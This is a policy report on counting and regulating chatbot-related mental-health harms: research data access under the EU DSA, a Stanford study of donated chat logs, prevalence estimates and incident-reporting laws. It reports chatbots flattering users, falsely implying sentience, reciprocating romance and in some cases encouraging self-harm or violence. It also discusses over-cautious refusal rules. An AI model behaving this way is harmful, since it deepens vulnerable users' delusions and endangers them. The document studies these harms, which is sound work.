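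Companies often justify refusals by arguing that the research is not exclusively about systemic risks in the EU, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). This could be a problem for chatbot research because if someone requests Reddit posts about delusions that developed during ChatGPT conversations, Reddit could argue that the risk comes from another company's product.

A separate procedure covers data that the public can't see. A delegated act, which fills in the details of the law, took effect in October 2025. European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describes the steps:

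1. The researcher applies through an online portal. They must work for a research organization, meet the conditions for public data and promise to publish the results free of charge. They must also show why they need each kind of data and each period.
2. The application goes to the regulator in the researcher's country or in the country where the company has its EU base. The first can give an opinion, but the second decides.
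3. Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends the company a formal request for the data or explains its refusal to the researcher. It can extend the deadline.
4. The company can ask for changes, for example because it doesn't have the data. It can also propose mediation, but the regulator has the final word. Commercial interests may justify stricter security but not an automatic refusal.
5. The researcher receives the data or analyzes them in a secure environment.

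Researchers don't have to be based in the EU, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). But they have to study risks there, so the procedure is a poor way to find out how many Americans are harmed.

The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most cases. In 2025 it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025).

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by May 19, 2026. According to Bruns's notes on a conference talk from September 16, regulators had not yet approved any.

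Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their rejected application for TikTok data on paid political content in *If at first you don’t succeed*. The application failed five of the seven criteria. They couldn't even prove that they worked for universities, because their documents weren't in a language the Irish regulator accepts. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal and later concluded that they should have treated it as a legal case, with help from their universities' lawyers and security staff.

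*Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that researchers also have to specify data they have never seen. Companies are supposed to help by publishing catalogues of their data, but Bruns describes the existing ones as superficial.

### Does the law cover ChatGPT?

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and Reddit a very large online platform. Both must meet the additional duties by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT appears to be the only stand-alone chatbot on the list of designated services.

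The designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. It's unclear whether researchers can also request data about ordinary conversations, which often involve no search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its messaging service. But they also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

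The distinction matters because delusions mostly develop in long conversations rather than in searches. If the law covers chats, researchers could ask for the yearly number of accounts with confirmed signs of distress, which OpenAI left out of its October 2025 estimates. This data is easier to specify because researchers already know that OpenAI has a classifier for such signs.

No one has yet tested this. The nearest precedent is AlgorithmWatch's request for data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above search results. That request concerns traffic to news sites. A decision can take 80 working days, so researchers are unlikely to get non-public data on ChatGPT before spring 2027.

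### Four ways to get private conversations

| Route | Who chooses the conversations | Main weakness for counting |
|---|---|---|
| Company summaries | The company, from all its users | Outsiders can't check how the company classified them |
| Donated logs | Users or relatives who volunteer | Nobody knows how many users the donors represent |
| Public chat collections | Users who agree to let strangers read their chats | People are less likely to confide in the chatbot |
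| Court or regulator's order | A judge, a regulator or the parties to a case | The data usually stay confidential |

Company summaries, such as OpenAI's estimates, come closest to covering all users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommends that companies also share anonymized records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities. In *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, Agnew, Moore and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, propose giving outside auditors access to chatbot models. Auditors could then test how a model replies to a deluded user, but they wouldn't learn how many such users there are.

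WildChat, one of the best-known public collections, came from people who got free access to ChatGPT on a website in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Such collections are useful for testing classifiers, but they are unlikely to include conversations that people want to keep private, such as those about a secret mission.

A court can make a company hand over far more data than it would volunteer. In November 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to give a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed, to newspapers that were suing it over copyright. If one conversation in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis, the sample would contain about 2,000 such conversations. But the newspapers' lawyers and experts can use the sample only for the lawsuit.

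Regulators can also demand information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The commission doesn't have to publish their answers.

### The Stanford study of donated logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* is the most detailed study of donated conversations. Its lead researcher, Jared Moore of Stanford, told Harrison Dupré that his team's previous work had used simulated users (*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, 2026).

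The team collected logs through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026 and through the Human Line Project. The 19 participants had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Only four participants gave their age or sex, and the team couldn't determine which model nine of the 19 had used.

After reading samples of the logs, the researchers wrote definitions of 28 features to look for, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. A version of Google's Gemini 3 then read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each definition fitted. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most features, but features involving self-harm or violence required at least 9.

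The researchers checked 560 of Gemini's decisions by hand. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.57 between Gemini and the majority of human raters and 0.61 among the raters themselves. But it varied greatly between features and was only 0.08 on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

| Feature | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| Any kind of sycophancy | More than 70% of chatbot messages |
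| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

All 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient, and nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, but users who were already deeply involved may also have been more likely to bring up romance.

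Two researchers read every message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked suicidal but only 82 of the 133 marked violent. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violence. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

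These results show what can happen in a harmful conversation, but not how common such conversations are, because the team recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them. It also left out logs without signs of delusions, and its final sample had 19 logs.

The study also can't show how dangerous a particular feature is. Suppose that 100 of a million users develop delusions, and that the chatbot claimed to be sentient to 95 of them. If it made the same claim to 50,000 of the other users, about one in 530 people who saw the claim developed delusions. If it made the claim to only 500 others, about one in six did. A researcher who studies only harmed users would find the same 95% in both cases. Applying the 28 definitions to logs from similar users who stayed well would help tell these cases apart.

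The Stanford team also had no diagnoses or medical outcomes. The planned UCSF study should fill that gap by pairing logs with clinical data. Basile (2026) reports in *AI-induced psychosis* that Karthik Sarma suggests companies could use the study's results to restrict access to a chatbot or alert a child's parents.

### Protecting the people in the data

Alerts like these could make people hide their distress. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers a week tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and 300 of them stop when they learn that it may contact their parents. The company's weekly count of these teenagers would fall by 30%, even though none of them felt better. Some of the 300 may have told nobody else.

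Researchers can also expose the people they study. If a paper quotes a Reddit post, anyone can search for the quoted sentence and may find the writer's account, with years of other posts. Private chats are harder to trace this way, but some of the Stanford participants had also told their stories to journalists, so readers might match a summary in the paper with a person named in the news.

Consent is difficult when someone other than the person harmed shares the story. A woman who posts about her brother's delusions may describe his illness, arrest and divorce without asking him. Relatives provided some of the Stanford logs. A log can also contain private details about a wife or colleague who has never used the chatbot. The Stanford team had approval from its university's ethics board, removed identifying details before analysis and decided not to release the full logs.

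The usual privacy protections all make the results less accurate or harder to check. Paraphrasing a quotation makes it harder to find, although a current AI model with web search may still find the original from its meaning. Paraphrasing also removes evidence that other researchers need. If a paper reports only that "the writer felt chosen by the chatbot", another rater can't judge whether the writer meant it literally.

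A secure data room keeps the original text but limits what researchers can do with it. Researchers who can't read the posts behind a total can't find out how many a classifier wrongly flagged. If they can't take records out, they can't check whether a person who posted on TikTok is already in a support group's collection. The DSA's rules are somewhat less restrictive than TikTok's clean room, because companies may not restrict the software that approved researchers use to analyze non-public data.

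Researchers can also send questions to a company's database and receive only totals. To protect individuals, the system can add random noise to each answer, a method called differential privacy. In a common version, the noise in a simple count has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14. Noise of that size hardly matters for a national total of 2,000 people, but a count of 12 people in one small town could easily come out as zero or 25.

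## What these counts can support in policy

While researchers wait for better data, journalists and officials rely on a handful of published percentages. These are the four main ones:

| Source | Who counts as a case | Denominator | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A user with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | ChatGPT users active in a given week | One week in 2025 | 0.07% |
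| Central Denmark Region | A patient whose notes suggest that chatbot use may have contributed to any psychiatric problem | 53,974 psychiatric patients | About 33 months | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues (Vanderbilt) | A patient with a psychotic disorder whose notes describe chatbot use that made it worse | 215,712 mental health patients | About 40 months | 0.013% |
| Alexander's survey | A person whom a blog reader believed to have shown signs of AI psychosis | About 623,400 relatives, co-workers and friends | Not stated, but Alexander treats it as a year | 0.012% |

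OpenAI's figure and the Danish figure are both 0.07% by coincidence. OpenAI counted anyone with signs of psychosis or mania, even if ChatGPT had nothing to do with the illness. The Danish team counted only patients whose chatbot use may have done harm, but included other problems such as eating disorders. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the 38 patients and mania in fewer than five, so the Danish share for the conditions OpenAI measured is below 0.03%, and those cases accumulated over 33 months.

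The Vanderbilt figure and Alexander's are also nearly equal, which should raise doubts about both, because people in mental health care are presumably at greater risk than the friends and relatives of blog readers. Spread evenly over the 40 months they cover, the Vanderbilt cases come to about 1 in 26,000 patients a year, a third of the yearly rate that Alexander estimated for his readers' friends and relatives. The true gap is smaller, since many patients weren't in care for the whole period. Clinicians probably recorded only some of the cases, and Alexander's readers probably reported some people who were merely eccentric.

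OpenAI's figures don't support the claim by Bergson and colleagues that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's evidence. They cite two of these figures, 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The share of users is more than five times theirs. The share of messages is closer, but it could correspond to very different shares of users. Suppose a million users send 50 messages each in a week, and 5,000 of those 50 million messages (0.01%) show signs of psychosis or mania. Those messages could come from 5,000 users (0.5%) sending one each, or from 100 users (0.01%) sending 50 each.

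The two counts also cover different lengths of time. If each of the 28 Vanderbilt patients was ill for 12 weeks, about two of them were ill in an average week of the study, or roughly one patient in 110,000. OpenAI's weekly share is about 80 times as high. OpenAI also counted people whom ChatGPT hadn't harmed, so this gap doesn't prove that either team made a mistake. The figures could confirm each other only if both teams had counted the same condition, over the same length of time, in similar people.

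### Which decisions the evidence can support

Some decisions need only a rough figure, or none at all.

| Decision | Evidence it needs | Best current source |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | A credible signal | Case reports, support-group accounts and patient records |
| Require a safeguard | A credible signal, an order of magnitude, and a test of whether the safeguard works | Chat logs, simulated conversations and rough estimates such as Alexander's |
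| Set a budget | An order of magnitude for the number of people who need help | Patient records for psychosis, population surveys for dependence |
| Judge whether a rule worked | A stable trend from before the rule to after it | Company records, if the definition stays the same |
| Compare products | An unbiased rate for each product | None yet |

In Aarhus University's article on the Danish study, Østergaard warns that chatbots are risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and he urges caution. His advice would be the same whether one such patient in 100 came to harm or one in 10,000. US state attorneys general acted on similar evidence in December 2025. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, they told leading AI companies that sycophantic and delusional output was a danger to the public, and asked for more safeguards.

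Before requiring a safeguard, a regulator should also ask whether the harm is common enough to justify the cost:

break-even rate = yearly cost per user ÷ (share of cases prevented × cost of one case)

Suppose a safeguard prevents a tenth of cases and each case costs the patient and society $50,000. If the safeguard costs one cent per user a year, it pays for itself when more than one user in 500,000 becomes ill each year. Even Alexander's strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 is five times that, so the regulator doesn't need a better estimate. If the safeguard costs $1 per user a year, the break-even rate is 1 in 5,000. Correcting Alexander's survey for unnoticed and mistaken cases gave rates from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 2,500, depending on the assumptions, so the regulator would need better data. The safeguard's cost should include the value of any benefit that users lose, for example when a chatbot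 becomes too cautious to be useful.

A health ministry could start its budget from Alexander's range. He reports in Astral Codex Ten that the results for Americans and non-Americans did not differ. In a country of 10 million people, his strict and loose rates would mean 100 to 1,250 new cases a year. Many of these people may already be in treatment, as most of the Vanderbilt patients had been, so the extra cost could be lower than if they were all new patients.

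OpenAI's percentages would be misleading for this purpose. Among 10 million people, 0.07% is 7,000 people a week, many of whom would have been ill even without ChatGPT. But the percentages are the right figures for a helpline estimating how many callers to expect if ChatGPT starts giving out its number, because a suicidal person needs help whatever the cause.

Nobody can yet say which chatbot is the most dangerous. Suppose two companies have equally healthy users, 0.07% of whom show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and both use classifiers that catch 90% of them. If one classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users and the second wrongly flags 0.2%, the companies will report 0.16% and 0.26%. The second product will look about 60% more dangerous because its classifier's false positive rate is a tenth of a percentage point higher.

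For now, a regulator could compare products by giving each the same simulated conversations, though this wouldn't show how many users each one harms.

### Whether to regulate now

Østergaard calls for regulation "at a central level". He argues that companies currently decide for themselves whether their products are safe enough, and that the evidence shows this to be "simply too risky". He compares chatbots with social media, which was used worldwide for about 20 years before countries began to regulate its effects on young people's mental health.

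The best argument for acting before the rate is known is that delay can harm people. Even one extra case of psychosis per 100,000 users a year would mean 12,000 extra cases a year among ChatGPT's users. That increase would be so small against the background rate that national statistics might never show it, so a government that waited for them might never act. A safeguard that prevented a quarter of these cases would spare 3,000 people for each year sooner that regulators required it.

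Companies also control much of the missing evidence. Frances and Ramos complained in Psychiatric Times (2025) that companies neither monitored harm carefully nor reported it openly. If regulators refuse to act without a reliable rate of harm, a company that opposes regulation has a reason not to measure it.

Researchers who put epidemiology first can point out that no one has established cause and effect. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't show that they do. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that sensational coverage could cause a moral panic, in which people treat ordinary experiences as illness and pay less attention to those who are really suffering.

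A false alarm could do direct harm if it led to a bad rule. The Danish records described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, almost as many as the 38 with possible harm. Suppose that a million distressed people talk to a chatbot in a week, and that it makes 1,000 of them worse but persuades 20,000 to call a helpline or see a doctor. A law that made the chatbot refuse all such conversations would protect the 1,000 but would also stop it from persuading the 20,000 to seek help. These numbers are invented, but a legislator could not use any of the four published percentages to avoid this mistake, because they leave out the people whom chatbots help.

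The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* calls for long-term population studies to establish how common the harm is, but it also suggests that clinicians explore restricting some patients' access to chatbots while they are acutely ill. Au Yeung and colleagues list the weaknesses of the evidence, but write that the debate over diagnosis "must not become a reason for delay".

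The more harm a rule would do if the alarm turned out to be false, the more evidence it should need. Requiring companies to test their chatbots on simulated users, monitor harm and share the results imposes a fairly small burden and is easy to reverse, so the existing evidence is enough to justify it. A ban on emotional conversations could deprive millions of people of something they value, so it would need good evidence about both harms and benefits. Østergaard doesn't specify in the Aarhus article which rules he wants, so his argument supports the less burdensome measures much better than a ban.

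In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) offer a way to combine the two positions. They argue that policymakers should use simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as observed harms, and they recommend policies that generate evidence. A government that follows this approach can pursue both regulation and epidemiology, since its first rules can produce the data that epidemiologists lack.

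### Reporting laws in December 2026

Few existing laws would produce such data on conversational harm.

| Law | Status | What companies must report | Conversational harms it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems | Nearly all harms from general-purpose chatbots |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Milder dependence, lost jobs and relationships, and anything the company never hears about |
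| California, SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model | Practically all |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Practically all |
| California, SB 243 | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 | How often a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services | Psychosis, dependence, eating disorders, and suicidal users who got no referral |
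| New York, AI companion law | In force | Nothing | All |
| US federal law | No general reporting duty for AI harms | Nothing | All |

The EU defines a serious incident fairly broadly. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that the definition includes death and serious harm to health. Under draft guidance on Article 73, serious harm includes a hospital stay or a "serious psychological condition", and the AI's contribution can be indirect. A psychotic episode that a chatbot made worse could easily qualify. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days, or within ten if someone died.

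However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, and a general-purpose chatbot is not normally one of them. The European Commission had expected the article to apply from August 2026, but amendments published in July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm COBALT notes that the Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, but these concern matters such as telling people that they are talking to an AI.

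For ChatGPT, Article 55 matters more. The draft guidance doesn't cover Article 55, so it is less clear which psychological harms a company must report. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues criticized the EU system because reports went to different authorities, none of which had a mandate to combine or publish them. The July amendments partly fix this. According to Orrick, the EU's AI Office now has sole authority over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and it will receive those providers' serious-incident reports. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and its models, so its reports should all go to the AI Office, though the public still may not see them.

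The American laws on powerful AI models are of little use here. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If 100 people killed themselves after separate conversations with the same chatbot, that would be 100 incidents, each far below the threshold.

SB 243 comes closest to requiring a count of harms, but it has companies report how many crisis-line referrals their chatbots make each year, which leaves out the users they fail to refer. Suppose that 1,000 users express suicidal thoughts and a companion chatbot refers 400 of them. If an update raises this to 900, the company's reported number more than doubles, although the number of users not referred has fallen from 600 to 100. New York's companion law requires a similar procedure for suicidal users but no annual figures.

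Gailmard, Spence and colleagues pointed out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that Congress had not passed any bill with adverse event reporting for AI by 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended preparing for AI incidents, but mostly in cybersecurity. No federal law requiring reports of harm from chatbot conversations appears to have passed since then.

### Proposals for a better system

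Gailmard and colleagues propose a two-tier system in which companies would have to report a narrow list of severe events, and anyone could choose to report milder harms. They warn that a broad or vague reporting duty could discourage companies from taking part or give the regulator too many poor reports. Designers must also decide what each report contains, who must file it, how quickly, who may see it, and what penalties and legal protections apply.

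For chatbots, the mandatory list might include deaths, hospital admissions and violence, whenever a company has reason to believe a conversation played a part. Reporting emotional dependence would be voluntary. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but few people would report slow harms voluntarily, so population surveys would have to measure them. Like drug-safety reports, the mandatory reports would still not give a rate of harm.

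Bommasani and colleagues also recommend adverse event reporting. They argue that existing agencies could deal with many of the problems it uncovers without new powers over AI. The law would need a threshold for which companies must report, and they mention computing power and the number of users as possible measures. For conversational harm, the number of users makes more sense, because a small company can build a companion app on an old, cheap model and still have millions of lonely customers. SB 53, which California passed a few months after their report came out, relies mainly on the computing power used for training.

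Au Yeung and colleagues propose building on the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in the UK report suspected side effects of medicines. They argue that the relevant knowledge is scattered: clinicians see patients but can't see inside the model, companies have the conversations but lack clinical expertise, and regulators can enforce rules but have no signal to act on. In their plan, clinicians would identify cases and report them through a standard channel. Researchers and companies would use the reports to find and fix the cause, and regulators would check that the fix had worked. They also want companies to give users and families an easy way to report harmful chatbot behavior.

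A chatbot Yellow Card is the most promising of the proposals for finding new kinds of harm, because the reports would not depend on what companies notice or choose to disclose. To avoid the gaps in the Human Line Project's data, it should ask which model the person used, when they used it, when symptoms first appeared, and whether they had any earlier illness. It should also ask whether investigators may contact the person and read the chat logs.

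The American Medical Association wrote to congressional groups in April 2026 asking for mandatory safety monitoring and adverse event reporting. It also wants chatbots to detect users at risk of self-harm and refer them to help. It acknowledges that AI tools may give more people access to mental health support. Its request focuses on chatbots in mental health care, and a law that narrow might not cover a man who became deluded while discussing physics with a general-purpose chatbot.

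### Why a reporting duty raises the count

A reporting duty raises the chance that someone records a harm, so the count can rise while the harm falls. Suppose a country has 10,000 serious conversational harms a year and people report 3% of them, or 300. A new law then requires a safeguard and company reports from the same day. The safeguard prevents 40% of the harms, leaving 6,000, but the share reported rises to 15%. The regulator receives 900 reports, three times as many as before, so a newspaper could reasonably conclude that the law had failed.

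The regulator could avoid this by introducing the reporting duty a year before the safeguard. It would then receive 1,500 reports in the first year and 900 in the second, and the 40% fall would be visible. A longer baseline would be better, because companies would probably still be learning how to find and report cases in the first year.

A duty to report harms can make the most careful company look the worst. Imagine two chatbots that each contribute to 1,000 serious harms a year. One company follows up on worrying conversations, makes it easy for families to complain, and finds 400 of the harms. The other hardly looks and finds 50. If the regulator publicly ranked or fined companies by the number of harms they reported, it would punish the company that searched harder and give both a reason to search less.

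A better rule would penalize a company for failing to look for harms or for hiding what it found, rather than for the number of harms it reports. The regulator could require every company to have independent clinicians review a random sample of its conversations, with the same sample size and case definition for all companies. The clinicians could then estimate how many harmful conversations each company had missed.
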